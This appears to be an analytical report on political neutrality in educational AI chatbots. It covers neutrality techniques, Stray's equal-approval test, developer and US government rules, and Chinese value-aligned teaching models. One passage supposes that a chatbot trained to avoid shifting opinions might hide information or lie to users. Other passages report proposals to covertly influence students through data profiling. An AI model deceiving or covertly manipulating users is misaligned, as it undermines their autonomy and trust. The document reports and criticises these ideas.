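Removing the randomness could make the slant worse. Suppose a single token decides whether an answer leans left (scored −1) or right (scored +1), and the model has a 51% chance of leaning left and a 49% chance of leaning right. With random choices, the average score is −0.02. If the developer makes the model always choose the most probable token, every pupil gets a left-leaning answer and the average becomes −1. Training the model to make each answer balanced would be better.

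The sampling argument therefore proves that a model can be even-handed on average without being even-handed in each answer, but it does not prove that a model cannot be both. Similarly, a model could push half a class to the left and half to the right without changing the class's average opinion.

### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for partial neutrality. They base this on Raz, who wrote in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and that people can deviate from it "to a greater or lesser extent". But Iwasa reads the same book as showing that a state cannot achieve neutrality or even approximate it.

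Raz's definition of neutrality helps explain the disagreement. He says people act neutrally if they can affect the fortunes of two parties and help or hinder both equally, because they see a reason to affect them equally. Help and hindrance come in degrees, so we can call one policy less neutral than another if we have a baseline. If we have no reason to prefer one baseline, the same policy could look almost neutral or very partial, depending on which we choose. A developer who claims that a new model is more neutral should therefore state the baseline, such as what pupils believed before they used it.

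Given a baseline, people can rank answers by how close they come to balance, even if perfect balance is unreachable. A reply that gives six good reasons for one side and none for the other is further from balance than one that gives four for one side and three for the other. People can agree on this without agreeing on what perfect balance would be.

Dai and Xiao draw a parallel with research on fair algorithms, where some ideals are mathematically incompatible. Take a program that flags people as likely to commit another crime. In any group, let *p* be the share of people who reoffend, PPV the share of flagged people who do, FNR the share of reoffenders the program misses, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flags. These quantities always satisfy this equation:

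FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose 50% of one group and 20% of another reoffend. In both groups, 80% of the people the program flags do reoffend, and it misses 20% of reoffenders. It will then wrongly flag 20% of the non-reoffenders in the first group but only 5% in the second. No program can close that gap while keeping the other figures the same. But Dai and Xiao report that when researchers allowed small differences between groups, tests on 18 real datasets suggested that the conflict was often less serious in practice than in theory.

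This is encouraging for neutrality, but the parallel is imperfect. Researchers can calculate these fairness measures from the same records, while political opponents may not even agree on what to count.

Patten avoids some of this difficulty by comparing what each side receives, regardless of how well it then does. He imagines a local authority that lets any group book a field for team sports. Many residents want to play softball, but there may be too few cricketers for a game. The authority has treated both groups equally because they have the same right to the field. Patten calls this neutrality of treatment, and it is close to even-handedness. A chatbot that writes equally good speeches for a large party and a tiny one would meet this standard, even if the tiny party won no votes. Teachers could check this by comparing the speeches, without knowing the developer's intentions or following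 pupils for years. Judging whether the speeches are equally good takes skill, but teachers already compare essays regularly.

### Whether neutrality is worth wanting

Fisher and colleagues treat the value of neutrality as a separate question. They say that neutrality supports people's freedom to decide for themselves and respects their viewpoints equally. They add that it is hard to know which view is best, and that reasonable people disagree. They also note that neutrality may be desirable for language models, as it is for institutions that serve the public, such as the media, governments and universities.

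They also give several reasons against seeking neutrality. People tend to prefer models that reinforce their views, and some may see attempts at neutrality as censorship. Private companies have free speech rights under the US Constitution. An answer that includes every viewpoint can overwhelm the reader. Information quality may vary between political viewpoints, so treating the viewpoints equally could mean including misinformation.

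Some of these objections matter little in a school. Pupils may enjoy being told they are right, but that does not help them learn to judge an argument. A company's right to make an opinionated chatbot gives a school no reason to use it. The risk of misinformation is more serious, but it mainly concerns facts. A chatbot can say plainly that vaccines do not cause autism and still be even-handed about whether vaccination should be compulsory.

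The reasons for neutrality are also open to dispute. Raz valued autonomy but rejected state neutrality. According to Wall, in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, Raz combined liberalism with perfectionism, the view that the state has a duty to promote the good of its people. However, Raz thought autonomy requires a range of worthwhile options, so his argument gives little support to a course that allows only one conclusion. Iwasa wants political discussion to give up the search for neutrality and ask which good we should seek. But schools have to teach children whose families disagree about that question before it is settled.

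Patten thinks that autonomy alone cannot justify a strict duty of neutrality, so he also appeals to fairness. In his example, a town uses general taxes to build an expensive lacrosse facility and provides nothing comparable for people with other interests. Residents who do not care about lacrosse have to pay for other people's enjoyment, which leaves them less money for their own goals. He treats fairness as a strong reason for neutrality that other considerations can sometimes outweigh.

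The fairness argument is especially strong for compulsory schooling. An adult who dislikes a chatbot's politics can use another one, but a pupil in a compulsory course may have to use the one the school provides. In a state school, taxpayers of every political view also help pay for the chatbot.

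## The view that neutrality can be approximated

A developer can make a chatbot's political answers fairer without making them perfectly neutral. Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality is impossible, but describe eight techniques for getting closer to it. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes measuring neutrality by asking people on each side whether an answer represents their view fairly. AI companies and the US government have also written neutrality rules.

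### Eight techniques

Fisher and colleagues write *M* for an AI system, *x* for the user's input and *M*(*x*) for the reply. They judge each technique by whether it gives users helpful information, avoids harm, is easy to interpret, treats viewpoints impartially and leaves users in control of what they can find out. The ratings in the table are their judgements rather than measurements.

| Technique | Definition | Useful | Safe | Clear | Fair | User in control |
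|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | *M*(*x*) = ∅ | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoidance | dist(*M*(*x*), {*y*\*}) > *k* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reasonable pluralism | *M*(*x*) = {*y*₁, …, *y*ₘ} | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output transparency | *M*(*x*) = {*y*ᵢ, *b*(*i*)} | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uniform neutrality | *M*(*x* given *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* given *L*) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
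| Reflective neutrality | For every user *U*ⱼ, use *M*ⱼ | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| System transparency | *M*ᵢ, *B*(*i*) | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Neutrality through diversity | Var({*M*₁(*x*), …, *M*ₙ(*x*)}) > *k* | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

If a chatbot refuses to discuss whether the voting age should fall, the pupil who asked learns nothing about the issue but can at least see that the chatbot has declined. Refusal can harm someone who needs the information, such as a member of a minority who asks what rights they have. A model that refuses only one side's requests is also biased overall, as the Oversight Board's flyers about Trump and Xi showed.

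Avoidance means saying something related without giving the direct answer, *y*\*. The function "dist" measures how far apart two texts are in meaning, and *k* is the minimum distance between the reply and *y*\*. Asked what share of a budget should go to schools, a chatbot might reply that schools serve pupils aged 5 to 18. If it gave the current share instead, some readers would take that as an endorsement. A larger *k* lowers this risk but makes the reply more frustrating. The formula doesn't require the reply to be relevant, so a reply on an unrelated topic would also satisfy it.

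Reasonable pluralism, in which the reply includes every reasonable viewpoint, comes closest to what teachers call balance. Fisher and colleagues take the name from Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague, but a developer has to decide what it covers. On the voting age, there might be two reasonable viewpoints, or three if the answer includes the view that sixteen-year-olds should vote only in local elections. An answer that includes every viewpoint soon becomes too long to read.

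A list of views can also create false balance by making a weak view look as credible as a strong one. The formula doesn't prevent this, because it has no term for how well the evidence supports each view. A developer could add one, but would then have to judge the arguments, as Hand's test requires.

Output transparency allows a one-sided reply if it comes with a description of its bias. Fisher and colleagues give the example, "As a vegan, I do not think it is right to eat meat." A model can try to describe its own bias, but they warn that this may amplify the bias. The one-sided content also remains in the reply, so it may still influence people who have read the description.

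Uniform neutrality applies to a system's behaviour over many conversations. The system should respond in much the same way whatever it knows about the user or the political topic. For example, it should tell voters in both conservative and liberal states where to register, and its replies to the same question about Trump and about Obama should be similarly warm.

This technique has the best ratings in the table, but its fairness rating is too high, because a chatbot that told every student in the world that one-party rule is the best form of government would also treat all its users alike. Uniform neutrality also conflicts with the Beutelsbach corrective, which calls for different emphases in China and in Germany.

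Reflective neutrality instead gives a user with bias *j* a model with the same bias. The name comes from counselling, where a therapist may repeat a patient's thought to stay neutral. A developer could train a small set of extra parameters for each user or, more cheaply, store a system prompt for each. Users would not have to put up with anyone else's politics, but they would also meet fewer opposing views. Yue and Chen make this complaint about chatbots that follow a student's line of thought, and it is hard to see a use for reflective neutrality in teaching.

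For system transparency, the developer publishes a description of the whole system's bias, *B*(*i*). Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label", modelled on food labels. It could show where the system stands on economic and social questions, what data went into it and who rated its answers. They want separate labels for different countries and languages, which makes sense because Waight and colleagues found that answers differed considerably between Chinese and English. Governments could make such labels compulsory, but a ruling party might then demand that they show how far each model supports the party's leader. Civil society organisations would be more independent, but they have less money and usually cannot force companies to cooperate.

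Under neutrality through diversity, each system may be biased, but users can choose among many systems or compare them, as they might with newspapers. The variance of the systems' answers must exceed a threshold, *k*. However, answers can vary this much and still all lean the same way. On a scale from −5 (far left) to +5 (far right), with 0 as balanced, four systems that score −1, −1, +1 and +1 have a variance of 1, but so do four that score +3, +3, +5 and +5. Diversity also does little for pupils whose school provides only one chatbot, unless a teacher puts the same question to several chatbots and has the class compare the answers.

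### Which techniques models use

Fisher and colleagues offer a decision tree for choosing a technique for a single reply. If the question is factual and undisputed, such as where to vote, the chatbot answers directly. If the user asks for a particular viewpoint, the chatbot provides it and labels it. If people commonly debate several views, the chatbot gives a balanced overview if feasible. If a balanced overview isn't feasible, as with "Who is the best president?", the chatbot gives partial information or avoids the question.

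The tree classifies "Should we have slavery?" as a question with little or no debate, which its designers had to decide in advance. Fisher and colleagues also consider letting users choose the replies they prefer. This approach would adapt better to unusual questions, but it could favour the majority's views.

They then tested which techniques ten models used on American political questions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures describe an earlier generation. The questions included 150 on contested political opinions, for which the researchers wanted several viewpoints. Another 48 were based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and the researchers wanted direct answers to these because they did not regard the rights as open to debate.

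| Model | Opinions: several views | Opinions: took a side without a label | Rights: direct answer | Rights: several views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 0.7% | 64.6% | 35.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98.0% | 0% | 8.3% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 92.0% | 8.1% | 64.6% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.1% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 77.1% |

Reasonable pluralism was clearly the usual technique for contested opinions. But a reply received this label for containing several views, whether or not it presented them equally well. An answer that gave four strong reasons for lowering the voting age and one weak reason against it could count as pluralism.

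On rights, Claude and R1 often treated questions as debatable when the researchers considered them settled, which is false balance by the researchers' standard. Someone who thinks that rights depend on a country's stage of development would disagree about which replies were at fault. The labels on rights are also shaky. GPT-4o labelled the replies, including its own, and when two people checked a sample, they agreed with it only 50% of the time on rights, compared with 75% across all the tasks.

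When a prompt assigned a Republican or Democratic viewpoint, Claude gave a labelled one-sided answer every time, R1 98% of the time, and GPT-4o 84% of the time. Teachers who want output transparency can therefore often get it by asking.

### Equal approval from both sides

Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, first rejects neutrality of effect. A developer could train a chatbot to have no influence on how people vote by measuring their intentions before and after conversations and adjusting the model until the difference disappeared. But people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and this training would penalise every change. The chatbot might hide important information, or even lie, to keep a user's opinion from changing.

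Stray proposes that chatbots aim for "maximum equal approval" on controversial topics. A chatbot should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on both sides. People can approve of an answer without agreeing with all of it, as long as it represents their own view fairly alongside the others. Stray does not treat a shift in opinion as proof of bias, since it may result from good arguments. Accuracy is not enough to rule out bias either, because a chatbot can mislead people using only true facts.

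Suppose a developer has three drafts of an answer about lowering the voting age and surveys supporters and opponents of the change:

| Draft | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Stray's rule selects B. Draft A has the same average as B, but it satisfies supporters much more than opponents. Draft C treats the sides equally, but most people on both sides think it represents them badly, perhaps because it is too vague. A developer would need to look at both the average and equality to choose B over the other two.

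Real surveys will rarely find exactly equal approval on both sides. Suppose draft D wins approval from 72% of supporters and 68% of opponents, with 400 people surveyed on each side. The margin of error for the difference is about 6 percentage points, so the two sides may approve equally. D also has higher approval than B on both sides, and it would be odd to reject it over a gap of 4 points.

Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously. On one reading, the developer should compare the drafts by their lower approval figure, which is 50 for A, 65 for B, 40 for C and 68 for D. This reading helps when one side is hard to please. If no more than 30% of opponents will approve of any draft, strict equality would require an answer that only 30% of supporters approve of, which would be worse for supporters and no better for opponents.

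False balance is a risk here too. People who believe that vaccines cause autism might refuse to approve any answer that denies it. Stray admits that the process will not always give an ideal result and presents it as a default for cases where more specific knowledge is lacking. A school could reduce the risk by settling the facts first and using approval only to choose among accurate drafts. The survey would still be useful, because people quickly notice when an answer leaves out their best argument.

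### Whose approval counts

The voting age has two obvious sides, but the student's question about democracy does not. A developer could survey Chinese and American citizens, or supporters and critics of one-party rule in both countries. These surveys could favour different answers. Imagine that 90% of the Chinese people surveyed support their political system and 10% would prefer competitive elections. If 80% of the supporters and 20% of the critics approve of a draft, the national figure is:

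0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%

The draft looks popular in China, although most critics of the government think it misrepresents them. Counting these critics as a separate group would reveal this, but people may not admit to a pollster that they oppose their government.

Stray's rule gives each side the same importance whatever its size. This protects minorities, but if every group counted as a side, a tiny fringe group would have as much influence as a major party. Someone therefore has to decide which groups qualify as sides, just as reasonable pluralism requires someone to decide which views are reasonable.

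A developer with users in many countries must also choose between one worldwide answer and a different answer for each country. A worldwide answer satisfies uniform neutrality, but people in some countries may feel that it ignores their debate. National answers would fit local debates better, but where schools and newspapers promote one view, those answers could repeat the local consensus. A school has an easier task, because it knows who its pupils are and can ask people with different opinions to review a few important answers before a lesson.

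### Developers' written rules

Developers have mostly relied on written instructions rather than surveys. OpenAI has changed its wording several times. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI updates policy, removes reference to 'politically unbiased' model*, the company removed the phrase "politically unbiased by default" from a policy paper on the American economy. A spokesperson said the change was meant to streamline the document and that other documents still stressed objectivity.

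OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) says that ChatGPT should be objective by default, especially on topics with competing political, cultural or ideological viewpoints. It says ChatGPT should help users explore several perspectives rather than simply echo their own. In its own tests, OpenAI looks for faults such as personal opinions, uneven coverage and charged language.

How firmly this default binds a school depends on OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave. The Spec ranks instructions by authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override its root and system rules. Instructions from developers, the customers who build applications on the model, rank next, followed by instructions from users. Some of the Spec's defaults can be overridden only by an explicit instruction, while hints from the context are enough to override its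 weakest guidelines. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the defaults that only an explicit instruction can override.

OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

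Unless someone requests it, OpenAI rejects what Fisher and colleagues call reflective neutrality. If a student asks why collective effort always holds talented people back, the model should not support the premise just to please the student. But a university could instruct the model to answer from the standpoint of official Chinese theory. The default therefore protects students from answers based on a guess about their politics, but it does not prevent a school from choosing the standpoint.

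OpenAI sets some limits on what others can change. The 2025 edition rules out using the models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, which could arguably cover Yan and Qin's proposal to influence resistant students without their noticing. OpenAI also says that adapting ChatGPT to a country should not override the stronger defaults unless the law requires it. That exception matters because a government can write its preferred account of history into law. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI pledges not to use its own system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity.

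These rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a standard of political even-handedness in November 2025. It says that Claude should generally not volunteer political opinions and should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. When asked, Claude should be able to make the best case for most viewpoints in terms their supporters would recognise. This resembles Stray's test, although Anthropic does not use a survey to choose each answer. The standard calls for several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, which gives Claude a reason not to treat every question as open. It does not settle whose consensus counts when Chinese and American scholars disagree.

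### The American order on "neutral" AI

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on the language models that the US government buys. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains that the models must follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order applies to federal purchasing, not to schools' choice of chatbots, but it could still affect schools if a company adjusts the model it sells to everyone to win government contracts.

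The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to use models that are "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and do not manipulate responses in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

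This rule combines neutrality of aim with transparency. A developer who secretly trained a model to praise one party would break it, but one who disclosed the slant might not. The ban on intentional judgements would also miss a slant that came unintentionally from the training text, as Waight and colleagues believe happened with Chinese state media. The broader requirement to be neutral might cover that slant, but an agency would then need a way to measure it.

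The order's neutrality is open to question. Crowell & Moring report that it lists "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the ideological biases it is meant to exclude. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, called this the main target. A rule that singles out one side's ideas as bias will not look neutral to that side, even if officials apply it carefully. Axios found the later guidance less political in tone and closer to ordinary rules for high-risk contracts.

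The government enforces the principles through contracts. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* tells agencies to add them to existing contracts where practicable, and a vendor that doesn't comply can lose its contract if it fails to fix the problem within a reasonable period. The guidance of 11 December 2025 gave agencies 90 days, until 11 March 2026 (Government Executive, 2025), to adopt procedures for checking compliance. National security systems are exempt, although the guidance encourages the agencies that run them to follow it.

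### Three answers about democracy

The first-year student who asks a model to compare Chinese and Western democracy would get very different help depending on whether the model uses avoidance, reasonable pluralism or output transparency.

An avoidant chatbot might say that China's National People's Congress first met in 1954 and that Britain's House of Commons has 650 members. Both facts are correct and unlikely to offend anyone, but they don't give the student a comparison, so this would be a poor answer in any lesson.

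With reasonable pluralism, the chatbot would first state the facts about how each country chooses its government. It would then explain why supporters of whole-process people's democracy value consultation and long-term planning, and why critics think leaders need to face competitive elections. It should also include the view of people who accept competitive elections but think money has too much influence on them, since people in "the West" disagree among themselves. This would partly address Yang's complaint about mechanical lists of institutions, because the student would learn what each system's defenders think it is for.

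With output transparency, the chatbot could say that it was answering from the standpoint of the Party's official theory before arguing that the Chinese system is more democratic. It could then argue the opposite from the standpoint of a liberal who believes in competitive elections. Each answer would be one-sided, but the student would know whose argument it was.

Reasonable pluralism is the best starting point for a lesson that aims at informed judgement, because students who have heard only one account cannot easily tell what a one-sided answer leaves out. Once they know the main arguments, the labelled answers would make good material for a debate. A teacher could give each half of the class the answer it is less likely to agree with and ask it to find that answer's strongest point.

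In a compulsory Chinese course, where the conclusion is fixed, an answer labelled as the official view would be more suitable and more honest than one that taught the same view while appearing to take no position.

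## The view that a teaching model should have declared values

When a course has a fixed conclusion, a developer can build the whole model around the values the course teaches, instead of only labelling individual answers. Chinese ministries have made this official policy, and scholars in schools of Marxism have published designs. Supporters openly give up neutrality. They expect any model to favour some values, so they want the school to choose and declare those values.

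### What Chinese rules require

Seven Chinese agencies, including the Ministry of Education, issued interim measures on generative AI that took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the core socialist values: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt universities that use the technology without offering it to the public, so a chatbot for one university's own students may not be covered.

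*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets out what upholding these values means in practice. It lists eight kinds of content that violate the core socialist values, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, and pornography. Developers must test their models with at least 2,000 questions. At least 90% of the answers sampled before filtering must be free of these eight risks and 23 others, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy.

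The standard also limits refusals to questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously try to draw out illegal content. Developers need a second set of at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, with at least 20 each on topics such as China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs. A specialised model may refuse questions outside its field, so a mathematics tutor could decline to discuss the political system. A model for ideological and political education could hardly use this exemption, because the political system is its subject.

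These rules mostly prohibit certain outputs. A chatbot could pass the tests by describing the National People's Congress accurately, without praising it. The demand for models that actively teach official values comes from education policy. In April 2025, nine government departments called for specialised models in several fields, and Zhang and Duan quote the passage, which puts ideological and political education first.

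A year later, the Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), issued with four other state bodies, repeated the call and added measures to carry it out. The state will organise national collections of training text for the subject. It will also develop education models for different stages of schooling and strengthen their "value alignment", so that schools and local governments do not each build poor models of their own. A security review is meant to keep the models' output positive and healthy. The ministry wants the education to be immersive and available at all times.

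### How to build one

Zhang and Duan, of South China University of Technology, describe three ways to make a specialised model for the subject. A developer can build one from scratch, rework the pretrained parts of an existing model, or add knowledge of the field to a complete general-purpose model and leave the model itself unchanged. They choose the last because it needs the least skill and computing power, with DeepSeek as their example of a base model.

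Specialists first write instructions, or "hard prompts", to bring out what the base model has already learned about the subject. A prompt for research might use technical terms, while one for a classroom would stay closer to everyday life. They try several versions and keep the ones that produce the best answers.

A "soft prompt" replaces the written instruction with one that the system learns. In the usual technique, this is a list of numbers, *P*, placed before the user's question, *x*. The developer leaves the model's own parameters, *θ*, unchanged and adjusts *P* to make approved answers, *y*, as probable as possible:

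maximise over *P*: Σ log *p*_θ(*y* | *P*, *x*)

Zhang and Duan propose that the system learn its soft prompts from the way teachers, students and researchers talk to it. They like that this is flexible and saves computing power. But soft prompts are a poor fit for a model with declared values, because they are lists of numbers in which nobody can read a political standpoint. A hard prompt is written in words, so a school can publish it for its students to read.

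The next step is to add knowledge that the base model lacks. Users can upload textbooks, papers and pictures, which Zhang and Duan expect to "feed" the model until it acquires the subject's own narrative style. That will happen only if the developer trains the model on the uploads, since storing a file does not change the model.

The developer can also give the system databases to search. Zhang and Duan would use a database of the Party's theory, the academic collections CNKI and Duxiu, and universities' own archives. The model could then quote the Party's latest wording without new training, and a teacher could look up its sources. However, a database of Party theory will contain the exact official position on elections and much less of its critics' writing.

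Finally, a panel of lecturers, researchers, administrators and technical staff independently and anonymously grades sample answers as good, fair or poor. They first check "value correctness" (*jiazhi zhengquexing*), meaning whether an answer follows Party and state policy, meets the requirements of mainstream ideology, avoids historical nihilism and gets authoritative wording right. They then check whether it suits the lesson and the students' age, and whether it is well written, with real references from official sources. Developers use the grades as human feedback to improve the model.

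The panel settles disputed answers by democratic centralism, the Party's rule that members may debate but must follow the collective decision. Recording only that decision could change what the model learns. Suppose six of ten experts prefer answer A and four prefer answer B. If the developer trains a reward model on the separate votes, using the formula for raters' choices given earlier, A's score should end up about 0.41 higher than B's, which corresponds to a 60% chance that an expert prefers A. If the developer records only the collective decision for A, training keeps pushing the scores apart, and a gap of 4 would mean a 98% chance. The four dissenting votes would have no influence on the model, which would predict near-unanimity on a question that split the experts six to four. Zhang and Duan do not specify how grades become scores, so a developer could still keep the separate votes.

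Zhang and Duan say that a specialised model is more professional, accurate, reliable and safe than a general-purpose one, but they report no test of this. Jiang and Zheng also want universities to build specialised models under their own control, because general-purpose models are trained on web data that nobody has strictly checked. Selecting training data carefully should reduce errors about doctrine, but it may leave other assumptions of the base model in place, such as those behind the American answers that Chinese models gave to moral surveys.

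### Systems in use

Several universities already run something of this kind. Besides the agents at Tsinghua and Huazhong, Yuan and Huang mention "UESTC Chip Partner" at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China. *AI辅导员“上岗”，如何破解日常思政教育难题* (Xu Ziwei and Wang Congcong, *China Youth Daily*, 2025) gives the most detailed account, describing "AI counsellors".

Chongqing University's counsellor, "Runxin", includes an agent based on more than 100,000 characters of letters and writings by revolutionary martyrs. Students can talk to it at any hour. The university also combines over 20 kinds of data, including grades and library loans, into a profile of each student. It then offers science students stories about serving the country through technology, and humanities students material on cultural confidence. Human reviewers check the political content, a filter blocks forbidden expressions,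 and students can report problems. Even so, students use Runxin mostly for routine questions and paperwork.

Beijing Jiaotong University's platform serves nearly 30,000 staff and students. In one campaign, it asked students whether they would go to work in China's poorer western regions. Of the 1,295 students surveyed, 32 (about 2.5%) said they wanted to. Counsellors followed up with those students, while the platform sent uninterested students material matched to their ambitions. For instance, students who preferred technical research received a case study of eastern high-tech companies helping to restore the environment in the west.

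Han Baitao, who leads the platform's development, told the newspaper that the system is closed. Its output follows fixed conditions, draws on approved material and passes through a filter for sensitive words. These restrictions should prevent most political errors, but a system this restricted provides little evidence about whether a model that converses freely can teach values reliably. The results so far measure only the platform's use, and Xu and Wang give no figure for how many students changed their minds after receiving the matched material.

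Labels can exaggerate what a system is for. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua's student AI growth assistant 'Xiaoda'* presents its chatbot, which all new students received in 2024, as a source of life guidance and self-knowledge, but Yuan and Huang count it among the successes of ideological and political teaching. The model in The Independent's *China's latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping's political ideology* is a similar case. Table.Media (2024) replied that it was mainly an administrative aid, for tasks such as navigating databases, and that Xi's philosophy played a secondary role.

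### A test of educational values

In *Edu-Values*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well models know the values that Chinese schools expect of teachers. They collected 1,318 questions from the 2014–2024 national teacher certification examinations and added 100 prompts designed to trick models into bad answers. The questions cover seven areas, including education law, professional ethics and teaching skills. One question is how a teacher should deal with a student's discriminatory remarks.

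Most questions are multiple choice and worth one point. The 133 that need a written answer are worth up to five. The whole test totals 1,950 points, which the researchers converted to a scale of 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the written answers after two education specialists had corrected its marking until it met their standards. The 21 models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a historical record.

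| Model | Overall | Education law | Professional ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-72B | 81.37 | 86.73 | 71.95 |
| ERNIE-4 | 80.72 | 85.07 | 73.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.26 | 81.07 | 72.55 |
| GPT-4 | 72.39 | 75.80 | 69.52 |
| Claude 3 | 72.04 | 70.63 | 75.06 |

Zhang and colleagues' scores do not support their conclusion that Chinese models consistently outperformed English ones in every area. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat four of the Chinese models overall, and Claude 3 came second among all 21 models in professional ethics. Chinese models did best in areas where local knowledge matters most, such as law.

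The researchers also let three models look up material from the benchmark while answering 100 new questions. Qwen-2's score rose from 82.3 to 87.0 and GPT-4's from 74.9 to 84.2. GPT-4's gain looks too large, because overall scores elsewhere in the results are close to the average of the seven areas, which for GPT-4 would be only 80.1. Some improvement was also to be expected, since the new questions came from the same examination and the same kind of trick prompt as the material the models could consult.

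Edu-Values supports one part of Zhang and Duan's design, since retrieval can bring answers closer to an approved standard. But the standard in Edu-Values is that of a good schoolteacher, and most of the questions have little to do with the Party's political theory. The 2025 national standard requires newer tests, with question sets updated every month. But each provider can assemble its own set, so pass rates of 95% at one company and 92% at another would not show which model follows the official values more closely.

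### Reasons for declaring values

One reason for declared values is honesty. Students who know that a chatbot teaches official theory can allow for this when reading its answers, as readers do with a party newspaper, but they have no reason to do so if they believe it is neutral. Weber and Freire disagreed about whether lecturers should take sides, but both would have preferred an open commitment to a concealed one.

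A declaration also lets teachers compare the model's answers with its stated values and complain when they differ. Zhang and Duan would make the developer, the institution that runs the model and the person who uses it jointly liable for what it produces, and each would have to prove that it was not at fault. It is easier to hold someone to a published commitment than to a vague promise of neutrality.

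How honest this is depends on what the school declares. The twelve core socialist values include democracy, freedom and equality, and an American school could adopt most of the list without changing what it teaches. The panel's criteria reveal far more, because they require agreement with Party policy. An honest declaration would include those criteria, the hard prompts, a list of the databases and the topics the model will not discuss. The national standard calls for developers to keep at least 10,000 keywords for detecting forbidden content and to update them weekly, and students could not learn what those keywords are from the twelve values.

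It also matters whether students hear the declaration. The national standard requires providers to tell users about a service's purpose, limitations, models and algorithms, but does not explicitly require them to state its political standpoint. The regulator and the lecturer may know that a chatbot teaches official theory while the student sees only a helpful study companion. Yan and Qin's proposal to influence resistant students without their noticing would remove the main advantage of declared values.

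Supporters also argue that every state teaches values. An English school could not use a chatbot that was neutral about racism, and a German civics course does not treat the constitution as one option among many. On this view, China differs from England and Germany in which values it teaches and how frankly it declares them.

The comparison shows that a school may have a declared standpoint, but not how much the standpoint should cover. A chatbot committed to the German constitution could still help a student argue for amending most of its articles. One committed to Party policy has a position on nearly every public question, and those positions change when the policy does.

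### Education or indoctrination

Critics object that such a model indoctrinates students. Philosophers of education have tried to distinguish teaching from indoctrination by the teacher's aim, the method, the content and the result for the student. Zhang and Duan's design comes closer to indoctrination by some of these criteria than by others.

The model uses some of the methods of good education. It cites sources, and Zhang and Duan want it to lead students through follow-up questions and develop their critical thinking. In a commentary printed with Xu and Wang's report, Liu Yang and Shen Zhao argue that technology should carry reasoning and not be a tool for pouring in ideas (*guanshu*). They warn universities against letting recommendation algorithms replace open dialogue about values, and against monitoring students so closely that they lose trust. Xi defends *guanshu*, so supporters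 of these models do not all agree on how to teach.

The aim is harder to defend. A panel that puts value correctness first will mark down an answer that contradicts Party policy, however good the evidence for it. If a historian found documents showing that the official account of a campaign was wrong, a chatbot that reported the finding might fail on historical nihilism, while one that repeated the old account would pass. The training would then teach the model to prefer the official account for a reason unrelated to its truth. Bringing students to believe the account in this way would be indoctrination by Hand's definition, even if the chatbot's arguments were polite and well sourced.

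A lecturer who regards the official theory as settled could compare it with physics. Physics teachers do not debate in every class whether gravity exists, and they mark down answers that deny it. Liberal schools also reject some conclusions in advance, such as the claim that one race should rule another. If the theory is true and the reasons for it are good, training a model to teach it is no worse than training one to teach physics.

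The comparison with physics fails because errors are found differently in the two subjects. A physicist who found that an established law failed in an experiment could publish the result, and if others replicated it, the textbook would change. Zhang and Duan's panel has no member whose job is to argue that an official position is mistaken, and the model's references should come from official authorities. Party policy does change, but a change starts with the Party, not with a student or a chatbot that noticed the problem. Supporters could answer much of this criticism by adding experts with opposing views to the panel and separating factual errors from departures from policy.

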